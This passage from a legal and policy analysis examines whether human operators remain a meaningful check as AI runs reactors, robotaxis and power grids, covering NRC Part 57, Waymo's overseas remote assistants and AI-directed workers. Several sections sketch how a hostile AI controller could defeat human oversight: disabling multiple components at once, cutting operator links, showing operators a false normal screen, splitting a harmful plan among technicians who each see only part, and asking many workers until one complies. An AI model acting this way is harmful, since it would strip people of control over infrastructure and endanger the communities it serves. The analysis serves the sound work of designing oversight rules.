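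The more likely result is an operator who qualifies on paper and almost never operates the plant. The NRC recognises that "very long periods may elapse" before anyone at some of these plants needs to manipulate the controls by hand. It would let the general licence continue as long as the person's job might require them to use the controls. A company could therefore name a licensed operator for each reactor, leave every decision to software, and still comply fully.

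Part 57 also uses "autonomous operation" in a narrow sense. The NRC describes it as performing operational and safety functions without relying on human intervention, external commands or "active control system input". On a strict reading, this means a reactor that physics keeps stable, such as one that produces less power as it heats up. A reactor that needs an AI system to make constant adjustments would not be autonomous in this sense, even if no human intervened. Part 57 might allow such a reactor under its other provisions, but the case for relying on physics does not automatically extend to software.

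### Accidents and hostile controllers

The NRC mainly argues that an operator adds little safety if the operator's actions cannot affect the outcome. To qualify for Part 57, a company must show that a serious accident would expose a member of the public to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The calculation assumes that this person stays at the worst spot outside the site and takes no protective action.

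The reactor may also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with about 70 to 150 tonnes in the large reactors that the NRC examined. The reactor's power must fall by itself as its temperature rises, and it must be able to shed leftover heat without powered cooling. The NRC concluded that designs like these can withstand accidents for long periods without operator action.

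The argument is strong for accidents. Operators can also make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island. If a reactor cools itself whatever anyone does, a rule that keeps four people beside it may do more for their jobs than for the safety of people living nearby.

Accident analysis mostly covers equipment failures and human mistakes, and the NRC's calculation assumes the failure of a single safety-related component. But an AI system that meant harm could disable several components at once, or wait until one was out for repair. It could also choose a sequence of commands so unlikely to occur by chance that no engineer had analysed it.

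How well a plant's accident analysis covers attacks depends on which of two methods the company uses. In the "maximum hypothetical accident" method, the company assumes a severe release of radioactive material, however improbable. If the dose stays under the limit even then, it matters less whether an accident or an attack caused the release. In the "maximum credible accident" method, the company can leave out events that it considers physically unrealistic or excessively pessimistic. An attacker might be able to cause some of those events, even if leaving them out is reasonable for accidents. A legislature that wanted to exempt passively safe plants from an operator requirement could insist on the first method, or on a test in which the control system issues the most damaging commands it can.

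The NRC's Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme, with stronger protection where an attack could do more harm. However, companies would not have to design their plants specifically to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States, an exemption that existing plants also have. Cybersecurity mainly keeps intruders out, and an AI system that the company had bought, installed and authorised to run the reactor would not be an intruder.

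The NRC gives a reason to keep people involved. Even at plants where it expects operators to have no safety role, it proposes letting generally licensed operators depart from the terms of the plant's licence in an emergency, because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". An operator hundreds of miles away could use that authority only if the communication link worked, and a hostile controller would have a strong reason to cut it.

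The NRC's criterion for operator-independent status also covers only harm from radiation, because the NRC's job is to protect the public from nuclear hazards. If software shut down the only reactor serving a remote town in January, nobody would receive a radiation dose, but people could freeze. A law on critical infrastructure would have to account for that harm.

For the argument from dependence, the main worry is almost the opposite, that the reactor will keep running. A microreactor that can supply a data centre for years without staff is close to what Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would need. People would still have to make the fuel, replace worn parts and move the reactor. But an operator on shift can refuse to work tonight, whereas a fuel supplier's refusal might not matter until the next refuelling, which could be years away. Removing the operator therefore delays the effect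 of human refusal, even if it does not increase the radiation risk.

In May 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to finish approvals for new reactor designs within 18 months, and Reuters reported criticism that his administration was making the agency less independent. Independence matters more when staffing plans replace fixed numbers, because a regulator under pressure can more easily accept an optimistic analysis of why one operator is enough than overlook a missing operator when the regulation requires four.

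### Laws that accept software as the driver

Road traffic law has dealt more openly with the absence of a human driver. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds many countries but not the United States, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A 2016 amendment accepted automated systems that the driver could override or switch off. Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, deems the driver requirement satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical regulations and its laws on how such vehicles may operate.

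The convention therefore still requires a driver, but software can meet the requirement. Part 57 would reach a similar result less directly, by still defining an operator as a human but no longer requiring one at the controls. The wording of Article 34bis is easier to debate, because a legislator who reads it can see that a machine is taking a person's place. The article also applies only in the country whose rules the system follows, so one country's acceptance of driverless cars does not bind its neighbours.

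A 2017 Texas law took a different approach. While an automated driving system was engaged, the law treated the system's owner as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences and the system itself as licensed to drive. The police could therefore still fine the owner, but nobody had to watch the road.

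## May the operator work from another country?

When a driverless taxi's software cannot interpret something, a person in a distant office can help. Some of these people work in a different country from the car. In early 2026 a US senator began asking companies about them. The companies' answers are useful evidence on remote operators in general, because the objections and defences would be much the same for a utility that wanted one person abroad to watch thirty sites.

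### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 4 February 2026. He said that a remote human may step in when a car meets an unusual situation, and that some of these people work abroad, including in the Philippines, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The day before, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts had written to Waymo and six other companies to ask how many such staff they had, where they worked and how often they intervened.

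Ryan McNamara, who runs Waymo's operations, replied in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the company has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half of its assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

That is roughly 43 cars for each assistant on duty, although some cars will be parked or charging. The software sends its questions to a pool of assistants, who do not watch particular cars, and whoever is free answers, typically within seconds. A question might be whether the cabin is clean or which path to take around an obstacle. McNamara said that the software resolves most questions itself before the answer arrives. Waymo provides over 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 for every hour that an assistant is on duty.

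Assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and good English. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, and both contractors and Waymo staff supervise them. Only a team in the United States deals with collisions and other complex events. That team can also make a stopped car move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had never done so outside training.

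### What the companies would not say

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Senator Edward J. Markey's office published on 31 March, gives the results for Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo was the only company with remote assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driving licence. Motional made exceptions to its licence requirement for a few staff who could not get a licence because of a disability.

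All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not material to judging its software. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly to be informative and that companies measure it differently. Both objections have some force, since a question about a dirty seat should not count the same as a question about a red light. But without any figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the assistants are an occasional backup or a routine part of driving. A regulator would also need to know how often a utility's overseas operator intervenes.

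The companies gave more information on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures, and Zoox's reported figure was a worst case of 333 milliseconds. The others gave these typical one-way delays:

| Company and location of assistants | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility, United States | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Waymo, United States | 150 milliseconds |
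| Nuro, United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 milliseconds |
| Motional, United States | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has established a corresponding limit for remote assistance.

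Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. But at the February hearing, Lars Moravy, the company's vice-president of vehicle engineering, testified that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to Futurism's *Splitting Hairs*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though Moravy was talking about protection from hackers and may have meant only that outsiders could not reach the controls.

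The companies also said their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this by citing a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's staff asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether the connection was slow, but did not establish either. The incident is therefore weak evidence against using foreign assistants, but much stronger evidence that a person who only gives advice can cause a car to break the law.

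Markey (2026) sent the report to the federal road safety regulator and asked it to investigate all the companies. He conceded that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard.

### When advice becomes driving

The law can treat a remote driver and a remote assistant very differently, even though they may sit at similar desks and watch similar video. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's new rules, defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time and who must hold the right class of licence for the vehicle. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, and the definition of this role does not include a licence requirement.

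The label also affects staffing, because a remote driver can drive only one car at a time, while one assistant can serve dozens.

The industry did much to draw this distinction between assistance and driving. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora, a driverless truck company, "led the charge" for clear definitions in an industry consortium. Under the consortium's 2023 guidance, an assistant provides information or advice, and the software alone determines how to act on it safely. When the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025, it used this guidance to check, among other things, whether the work counted as assistance or driving.

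Waymo maintains that its software always performs the driving task. Its *Advice, not control* states that the service "does not rely on remote drivers". McNamara's letter cites a video in which an assistant suggested a path and the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to ride through.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks this defence avoids the question. Waymo said at the hearing that an assistant's answer is "just one additional input". Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the same is true of an accelerator pedal, because in modern cars a computer combines the pedal's signal with many others before it sets the power sent to the wheels. The person pressing the pedal is still driving. He argued that an assistant who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is likewise completing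 part of the driving task, and said that this had happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

Koopman suggested that when a Waymo car asks for help, it might drop for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, where the software drives without supervision under set conditions, to Level 2, where a human driver has to supervise. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* goes further and describes the assistance label as a way for companies to dodge accountability for removing safety drivers too early.

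Waymo's description seems to fit the cyclist case, where the software could reject the path because the car's own sensors showed a bicycle. Koopman's seems to fit better when, as with the school bus, the software requests help because the sensors could not settle the matter. The software then has much less basis for rejecting the assistant's answer, so that answer may decide what the car does.

Waymo can reasonably reply that a passenger who tells the driver a red light is green does not become the driver, even if the driver believes it. But that driver is a person who can be fined or lose a licence, whereas a car, as Koopman notes, cannot be legally responsible for anything. If the assistant is not the driver either, responsibility has to fall on the company, and this needs to be explicit in law.

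California's draft wording could support Koopman. It lists recognising objects and events as part of the driving task, so someone who identifies a red light for a moving car is arguably performing part of that task in real time. A company would answer that identifying the light is only "information", which an assistant may provide. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, recommended that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it isn't.

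Grid operators could exploit the same ambiguity. Suppose the AI system in the imaginary control room cannot tell whether a high temperature reading means an overloaded line or a broken sensor. It asks an "adviser" in another country, who replies that the line is overloaded, so the system opens the breaker. Although this answer led to the power being cut off, the adviser did not touch a control or send a command. A definition by act would therefore not count them as an operator, and a rule about where operators work would not apply to them.

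### A bill to keep remote staff in the United States

On 22 May 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport funding bill that also covers automated commercial vehicles. The bill would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers to be "physically located within the United States" or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Because the requirement covers all three jobs, a company could not avoid it by calling a driver an assistant.

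The bill also treats remote assistants more like remote drivers. According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, both would need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) quotes the bill's phrase "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task". The drafters evidently accepted that someone with the title of assistant can still do some of the driving.

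However, the rules would mainly cover vehicles that weigh at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or carry many passengers or hazardous materials. Sidley notes that most robotaxis fall outside them. Waymo could have kept its staff in the Philippines, even though Sidley thinks the location clause was probably a response to the hearing where Waymo disclosed them.

The bill would require remote staff to be in the country, and for school buses and hazardous cargo it would also require a human operator in the vehicle. Sidley questions whether this second requirement makes sense, since the manufacturer must already show that its automated vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. One possible answer is that a person on board could still act if the software failed in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

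The bill is not law and probably won't become law in its current form. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, reported on 6 November that the full House had never debated or voted on it and was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left. Davis works for Transportation for America, an advocacy group that opposes the bill. Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, explains that Congress had meanwhile extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins in January. But Davis reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee then, wants to start from this bill. The location clause may therefore return.

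Some companies have adopted the restriction voluntarily. In August the trucking company Bot Auto promised to keep its remote assistants in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Without a law, a company can withdraw such a promise whenever foreign staff become attractive enough.

### Rules in other places

California relies more on qualifications. The rules it adopted on 28 April set licensing, permit and training standards for remote staff, including assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The January draft's definitions require only that a remote driver or assistant be somewhere other than the driver's seat, and do not distinguish between staff in California and staff abroad.

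Germany treats remote driving and remote supervision as separate legal roles. Since 1 December 2025, a five-year trial ordinance has let people drive vehicles on public roads from a control station. The person at the station counts as the driver. Companies need advance approval for the areas where they operate, so the authorities can ask about the control station before any vehicle is on the road. An older German law on autonomous vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Someone who does roughly what a Waymo assistant does therefore has a defined role and duties under German law without having to count as a driver.

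The Law Commission of England and Wales took the firmest position on driving from abroad, advising the UK government in February 2023 to prohibit it until suitable international agreements are in place. It reasoned that the authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver overseas. The advice concerned people who drive remotely, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide whether someone who identifies traffic lights for a car is driving it.

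In international shipping, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires the country whose flag a ship flies to exercise jurisdiction over its master, officers and crew. The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships keeps a human master for each ship but allows the master to work from a control centre on land. If the master of a Norwegian-flagged ship worked in India, Norway would have authority over how the master runs the ship, but Norwegian inspectors could not enter the control centre without India's cooperation.

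American grid rules are more specific about who staffs a control room than about where it is. NERC's standard on the loss of a control centre requires grid operators to record where their backup is and have it fully working within two hours, but does not appear to require the main or backup site to be in the United States. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, based in Indiana, already coordinates grid reliability for the Canadian province of Manitoba. A 2021 Texas law bars contracts that would give remote control of critical infrastructure to companies owned by or based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Because the ban depends on who the contractor is, a Texas utility could apparently hire a French company whose operators work in the Philippines.

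### Four objections to distance

A rule about where the operator must be is easy to write and to check, but it's a good rule only if being in another country affects the risk. Critics of overseas operators worry about delay, security, skill and whether the authorities can reach the operator. The first three concerns also apply to domestic remote centres.

Delay depends more on the network than on the distance. Waymo's two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Motional's video takes longer to reach its American staff than Waymo's takes to reach the Philippines, and May Mobility's worst delay, 500 milliseconds, occurred with all of its assistants in Michigan. Waymo's overseas link is still 100 milliseconds slower than its domestic one, which could matter for someone steering a car but matters much less for someone who needs several seconds to look at a picture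 and answer a question. A limit in milliseconds, suited to the task, would address delay directly.

The system also has to stay safe if the connection fails. Driverless cars are designed to pull over, which is usually safe, but a power grid has no equivalent. Disconnecting an overloaded line may protect it while shifting the current to other lines, which may then overload too. A remote grid operator therefore needs a better fallback than a driverless car's remote assistant does, even if the control room is only in the next town.

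Locating a control centre in another country adds some security risks. The foreign government could order the centre to hand over data or stop work, and the long connection may pass through networks that the utility's own government does not regulate. Hackers, bribery and dishonest staff are threats whether the centre is at home or abroad.

A domestic centre shares a more basic weakness with a foreign one, because its operators also see only what the system transmits. A hostile AI that controlled the connection could show a normal screen to an operator in Ohio or Manila and ignore the stop button. The Ukrainian utility workers who bypassed the hacked computers in 2015 could not have done so remotely. As a barrier to an AI takeover, requiring operators to be in the country is a poor substitute for requiring some of them to be on site.

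It is easier to test operators' skill than to infer it from where they live. Markey's report argues that a foreign driving licence is no substitute for a US one because road rules differ. That is a fair objection to relying on a Philippine licence alone, and Waymo addresses it with its own training and tests. An American licence is also weak evidence that a driver knows local conditions, since a driver from rural Maine may never have seen a San Francisco tram stop. The NRC deals with the same problem by licensing reactor operators for a particular facility. A grid rule could require operators to pass an examination on the network they will run, wherever they live.

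One advantage of foreign staff is that some can cover the American night during their normal waking hours. When it is 3 a.m. in Los Angeles in winter, it is 7 p.m. in the Philippines. Aurora's assistants all work in the United States and cover the night with 12-hour shifts.

The strongest reason for a location rule is that courts and police can reach a domestic operator. A Texas investigator who wants to question an assistant in Michigan can use established procedures between states. Questioning one in the Philippines requires a request to another government, which may take months or fail. Surprise inspections are even harder. The NRC could close Peach Bottom after it learned that operators had been asleep, but an American inspector has no right to enter an office in Manila unannounced to check whether operators are awake.

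A legislature can reduce this problem by holding the company responsible. California's new rules let police cite an autonomous vehicle company for its cars' traffic violations, and the BUILD America 250 Act would normally give the manufacturer of a highly automated truck the duties of a human driver. Under either approach, the authorities can penalise the company without finding the assistant. This may also be fairer than prosecuting a contractor's employee who had a few seconds to answer a question. But fining the company doesn't produce a witness or preserve records held in a foreign office. A law that allowed overseas operators would probably have to make the company keep the logs in the country where its vehicles drive and make staff available for questioning.

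### Thirty alarms at once

None of these location rules limits how many sites one person may supervise. Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, and the NRC's proposal for microreactors leaves the number to each company's staffing plan. The BUILD America 250 Act would only require a committee to recommend a limit. According to Peters and colleagues, the committee would consider how many vehicles a remote human "may be responsible for without reducing the level of public safety".

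The number of sites per operator can look safe on ordinary days and still be too high in an emergency. Suppose the certified operator abroad watches thirty sites, each site raises one alarm a day at a random time, and each alarm takes three minutes to deal with. The alarms take up 90 minutes a day, and by a standard queueing formula, the average alarm waits about six seconds. On these figures, the utility could reasonably argue that thirty sites are too few to keep one person busy.

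Now suppose that a storm sets off an alarm at all thirty sites at once. The operator deals with the first immediately, the second after three minutes and the third after six. The thirtieth waits until the operator has finished with the other 29, which takes 87 minutes. Adding operators shortens the queue:

| Operators | Sites per operator | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 43.5 minutes | 87 minutes |
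| 2 | 15 | 21 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 5 | 6 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 3 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 30 | 1 | None | None |

In practice the operator would try to deal with the most dangerous alarm first, though sorting the alarms also takes time. If the operator looks at each one for ten seconds before choosing, nobody starts work on any of them for five minutes. The AI system could sort them instantly, but a sorting error could put the worst fault last.

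Waymo had a queue like this in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests had created a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion. The pool of assistants was presumably large enough for a normal Saturday, but the power cut produced many similar requests at once, as storms and software faults do on a grid.

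Large remote centres can share operators between regions, which would help during a local storm because staff whose own sites are quiet can take some of the alarms. Sharing helps much less if every site runs the same software and a bad update sets off all the alarms at once.

A limit on the number of sites per operator would be simple to enforce but crude, since thirty small pumping stations may need less attention than two large substations. A limit on how long the last alarm waits for a response would be closer to what matters. A regulator could test it by sending the control centre thirty simulated alarms without warning and timing the response to the thirtieth. To meet a six-minute limit, the utility in this example would need ten operators available, whichever country they were in.

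## Is a worker who carries out an AI system's instructions an operator?

In arrangement D, the AI system chooses which switch to open, and the technician drives to the substation and opens it. The technician decides nothing, whereas a remote operator who faces thirty alarms still decides what to do about each of them. Because the technician has to be on site, a ban on foreign control rooms would not affect this arrangement, and a rule that required a person to operate the equipment by hand would encourage it.

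### People who already take instructions from software

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people, is the clearest example so far of workers carrying out an AI system's instructions. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, launched it with Patricia Tani in early February 2026. People list their skills and location, and an agent picks someone, assigns a task and pays in cryptocurrency afterwards, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists deliveries, taking photos and attending events among the typical tasks.

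It is hard to tell how much work the site arranges. According to Liteplo's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user. Landes reported in *Rent-a-Human* that only 83 profiles were visible when the site claimed more than 70,000 sign-ups. Thirty people applied to do a $40 errand to the post office, but it remained undone. A reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

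In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. The arrangement was closer to ordinary management, with Claude choosing the stock, setting the prices and asking Andon Labs staff to fill the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods for less than they had cost. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is far less capable than current models, so the losses are weak evidence of how an AI manager would do now.

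Software already assigns work on a much larger scale. Uber's software has matched drivers to passengers for years, although drivers can decline rides and don't need instructions on how to drive. None of these cases involves critical infrastructure, and a utility could learn little from them about how reliable such labour would be.

### Why this may come before robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI-directed human labour to transform physical work before robots take it over. Their note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides industrial automation into three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, then run factories staffed by robots, and eventually use machines built on an atomic scale.

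The argument for expecting AI to direct workers before it replaces them is that directing a worker takes only cognitive ability and something like a phone with a camera and microphone, while replacing one also takes a capable robot. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master cognitive tasks first, because there is more data on how people do them and they don't involve the difficulties of acting in the physical world. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of humanoid robots.

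They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Real-time advice might make workers twice as productive, better planning might make firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people leave desk jobs that AI has taken over. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. They call the note rough, and the figure may be too high. The best firms presumably owe part of their lead to having the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains may count some of the benefit twice. The order of the stages does not depend on the figure.

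If this order is right, a law that only required people to do the physical work would restrain AI systems least in the first stage, because a person could turn every valve while an AI system decided when to turn it.

### Does the software "direct" the worker?

The technician in arrangement D is an operator under a definition based on what a person does. A licence requirement would only limit which technicians the utility could send, and a certified technician can follow the software's instructions just as closely as an uncertified one.

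American nuclear law goes further by requiring people who direct licensed work to hold a senior operator's licence. NRC's *Subpart F* (2021), an early draft of Part 53 that adapted the wording of the existing rules, would have let a person without a licence use the controls to load or unload fuel "under the direction and in the presence of" a certified or senior operator. That person needed no licence because someone qualified was present and making the decisions.

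That is almost the reverse of arrangement D, where the technician may hold a certificate but nobody qualified makes the decisions. If a grid rule copied the exemption, a utility could send an uncertified technician to the substation, but a certified operator would have to go with the technician and give the instructions.

Proposed Part 57 would still leave auxiliary operators unlicensed. The 2021 draft described them as people who "operate plant components", which could include a cooling-water valve that is not legally one of the reactor's controls. An auxiliary operator could therefore spend a shift turning valves selected by software and not need a licence, although the plant's staffing plan might call for someone to supervise.

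The NRC's existing rules on drug testing and working hours cover people who direct certain operations and maintenance on site. For Part 57 plants, the proposal would extend these rules to people who direct such work from a remote facility. The rules apply to individuals and would make little sense for software, which can't be impaired by drugs or fatigue.

None of these provisions settles whether an AI system that gives instructions is "directing" in the legal sense. A company could compare the system to the written procedures that nuclear operators follow, which nobody regards as directing them. On this view, a licensed technician who follows the software is using a tool and remains fully responsible. But people write and approve a procedure in advance, so a person has decided on each step. An AI system may compose its instruction a second before the technician hears it, and no person may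 have considered that step.

A regulator could reply that the software performs the function of directing, whatever the company calls it. Only an individual can hold a senior operator's licence, so a plant where software did all the directing would be breaking the rules. This reading seems to fit the rules' purpose better. However, a company could make the breach hard to prove by designating a senior operator who passed on whatever the software proposed.

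California has come closest to answering this question with AB 1979, a health care law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), the law bars clinics and hospitals from using AI to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in clinical work that requires a licence. It also bars them from letting AI do such work independently. The official summary mentions only the second ban, but the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes both in the July version of the bill.

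The four verbs make it hard to argue that the software only provides information. A clinic could not have an AI system talk a receptionist through an examination that only a nurse may perform. The same wording, applied to the grid, would stop a utility from sending an uncertified technician to do a certified operator's work by following the software's instructions.

The ban does not cover instructions to people who hold a licence. For them, AB 1979 requires a clinic to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that they retain the ability to exercise independent professional judgment. CalMatters' record of the amendments shows that a stricter earlier version required clinics to ensure that a professional "exercises" that judgment when approving a decision, and that no clinical decision rests solely on the system's output. Legislators removed both requirements. A nurse who could disagree with the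 software but never does would satisfy the final wording, just as an inattentive overseer might satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

### Labour laws on automated management

Labour law has more rules on software that manages workers. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work that customers order online, such as food delivery. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

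Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and can have the platform review them, normally within two weeks. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee the effects of these systems. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act does not give overseers this protection, and a grid rule could usefully include it.

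The directive would do little for a power grid in other respects. A utility that employs its own technicians is probably not a platform. Even if it were, the overseers would check whether the software overworked the technicians or treated them unfairly. They could review every assignment for those faults without considering whether opening a particular switch would black out a town.

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, has a similar limit. According to *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (Kobie, 2026), people can still work for a robot, but a robot can't fire or discipline them without human oversight. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 but signed this one on the same day as AB 1979, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored the bill. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027.

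The act's review duty is fairly demanding. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision with evidence such as personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. If the human cannot corroborate the system's output, the employer may not use that output. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied, much as the Amsterdam court expected Uber to do. The penalty is $500 per violation.

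Suppose the technician refuses to open a switch and the software recommends a written warning. A manager who checks the log and confirms the refusal has probably corroborated the output. The review duty does not require the manager to ask whether the instruction was a good one. A separate clause forbids employers to use automated systems to break health and safety laws. That clause would help if the instruction put the technician in danger, but it may not help if the technician refused because the switch supplied a hospital.

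The final text also covers only employees, so most people who take jobs through a site like RentAHuman would probably have no protection under the act. An earlier version referred to "workers" and to "deactivation", the usual term for closing a gig worker's account.

### The competent person

US workplace safety rules for construction define a "competent person" as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards to workers and has the authority to correct them promptly. The definition does not require a licence. An experienced worker without the authority to correct hazards does not qualify, and neither does a manager who has that authority but wouldn't recognise a dangerous trench.

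Under the rules, the competent person at an excavation must also inspect the trench every day before work starts and again after rain. If there are signs that it might collapse, the employer must get the workers out until it is safe. Even if an AI system chose where to dig, how deep and in what order, the employer would still need someone on site who understood trenches and could halt the work.

A technician who only follows the software's instructions would fail this test if they could not recognise a dangerous instruction or had no authority to reject one. The test is therefore a better starting point for a grid rule than either of the laws on automated management. It would need one large change, because it covers only hazards to workers. Opening a switch may be safe for the technician but disastrous for a hospital twenty miles away. To recognise that danger, the technician would need information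 about the rest of the network. People in the field usually get this from the control room, so if the AI system runs the control room, the information comes from the system the technician is supposed to check.

### Can the worker refuse?

A worker who only follows an AI system's instructions can still refuse one. This is a serious objection to treating such workers as extensions of the machine, since the argument from dependence relies on people being able to withhold their labour. A person on site may also notice something the software has missed, such as a smell of gas or a repair crew on a line that the software shows as empty.

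American law protects some workers who refuse instructions. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them, which applies when workers reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to go through the usual channels. Like the competent-person rule, it covers danger to the workers themselves. Federal law gives nuclear workers a broader right to refuse anything that nuclear law forbids, as long as they have told their employer why it is illegal.

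A California bill, AB 2575, would have protected health workers who disagreed with AI. National Nurses United, a union, said it protected their right to override unsafe outputs without retaliation. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), a spring version barred employers from retaliating against workers solely because they had overridden or relied on a system's output. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575*, the bill would also have stopped an AI system's developer or deployer from escaping liability by blaming the worker who failed to override it, which would have directly remedied the moral crumple zone. The bill passed the legislature but is not on the federation's list of signed bills. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that Newsom vetoed two AI bills that would have protected health care workers. AB 2575 was probably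 one of them.

A legal right to refuse is of little use to someone who can't tell that an instruction is harmful. A utility with an AI system that gives step-by-step directions can hire people who, unlike the Ukrainian workers of 2015, have never had to learn how the network works. Experienced staff may also lose some of their skill after a few years of being told which switch to open.

A worker may also understand the task but see only part of the plan. Suppose that three lines supply a town and any two can carry its load. The software instructs one technician to take the first line out of service for maintenance and another, fifty miles away, to do the same with the second. Either instruction would be harmless by itself, but when the technicians carry out both, the third line overloads and trips, and the town loses power. Both technicians might have refused if they had known about each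 other's job, but only the software had information about both.

Finally, a refusal matters only if the AI system can't ask somebody else. Suppose nine people in ten would refuse a harmful instruction. If only one technician can carry it out, the chance that it happens is 10 per cent. If the system can ask 30 people, the number who applied for the $40 errand, the chance that at least one agrees is about 96 per cent.

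A plan that needs 30 people, each with a separate part and no substitute, has very different odds. Even if only one person in ten would refuse, the chance that all 30 go along with it is about 4 per cent. Both calculations assume that people decide independently. In practice, someone who refuses may warn the others, which would make refusal more effective.

Taking instructions from an AI system may make workers easier to replace. Davidson and Hadshar suggest in a footnote that pay could become more equal if AI systems control workers' movements closely enough to make the workers interchangeable. A utility with interchangeable technicians would spend less on training and have less trouble when one leaves. It could also replace a technician within an hour of their refusing an instruction.

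Nuclear licensing makes it much slower to replace operators who refuse an order. Each licence is tied to one facility, so the company can't bring in licensed staff from another plant the same day. A local examination for grid technicians would make it similarly hard to replace those who refuse, provided that the utility could not certify a hundred spare technicians in advance.

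## What human-review rules have legislators drafted for critical infrastructure?

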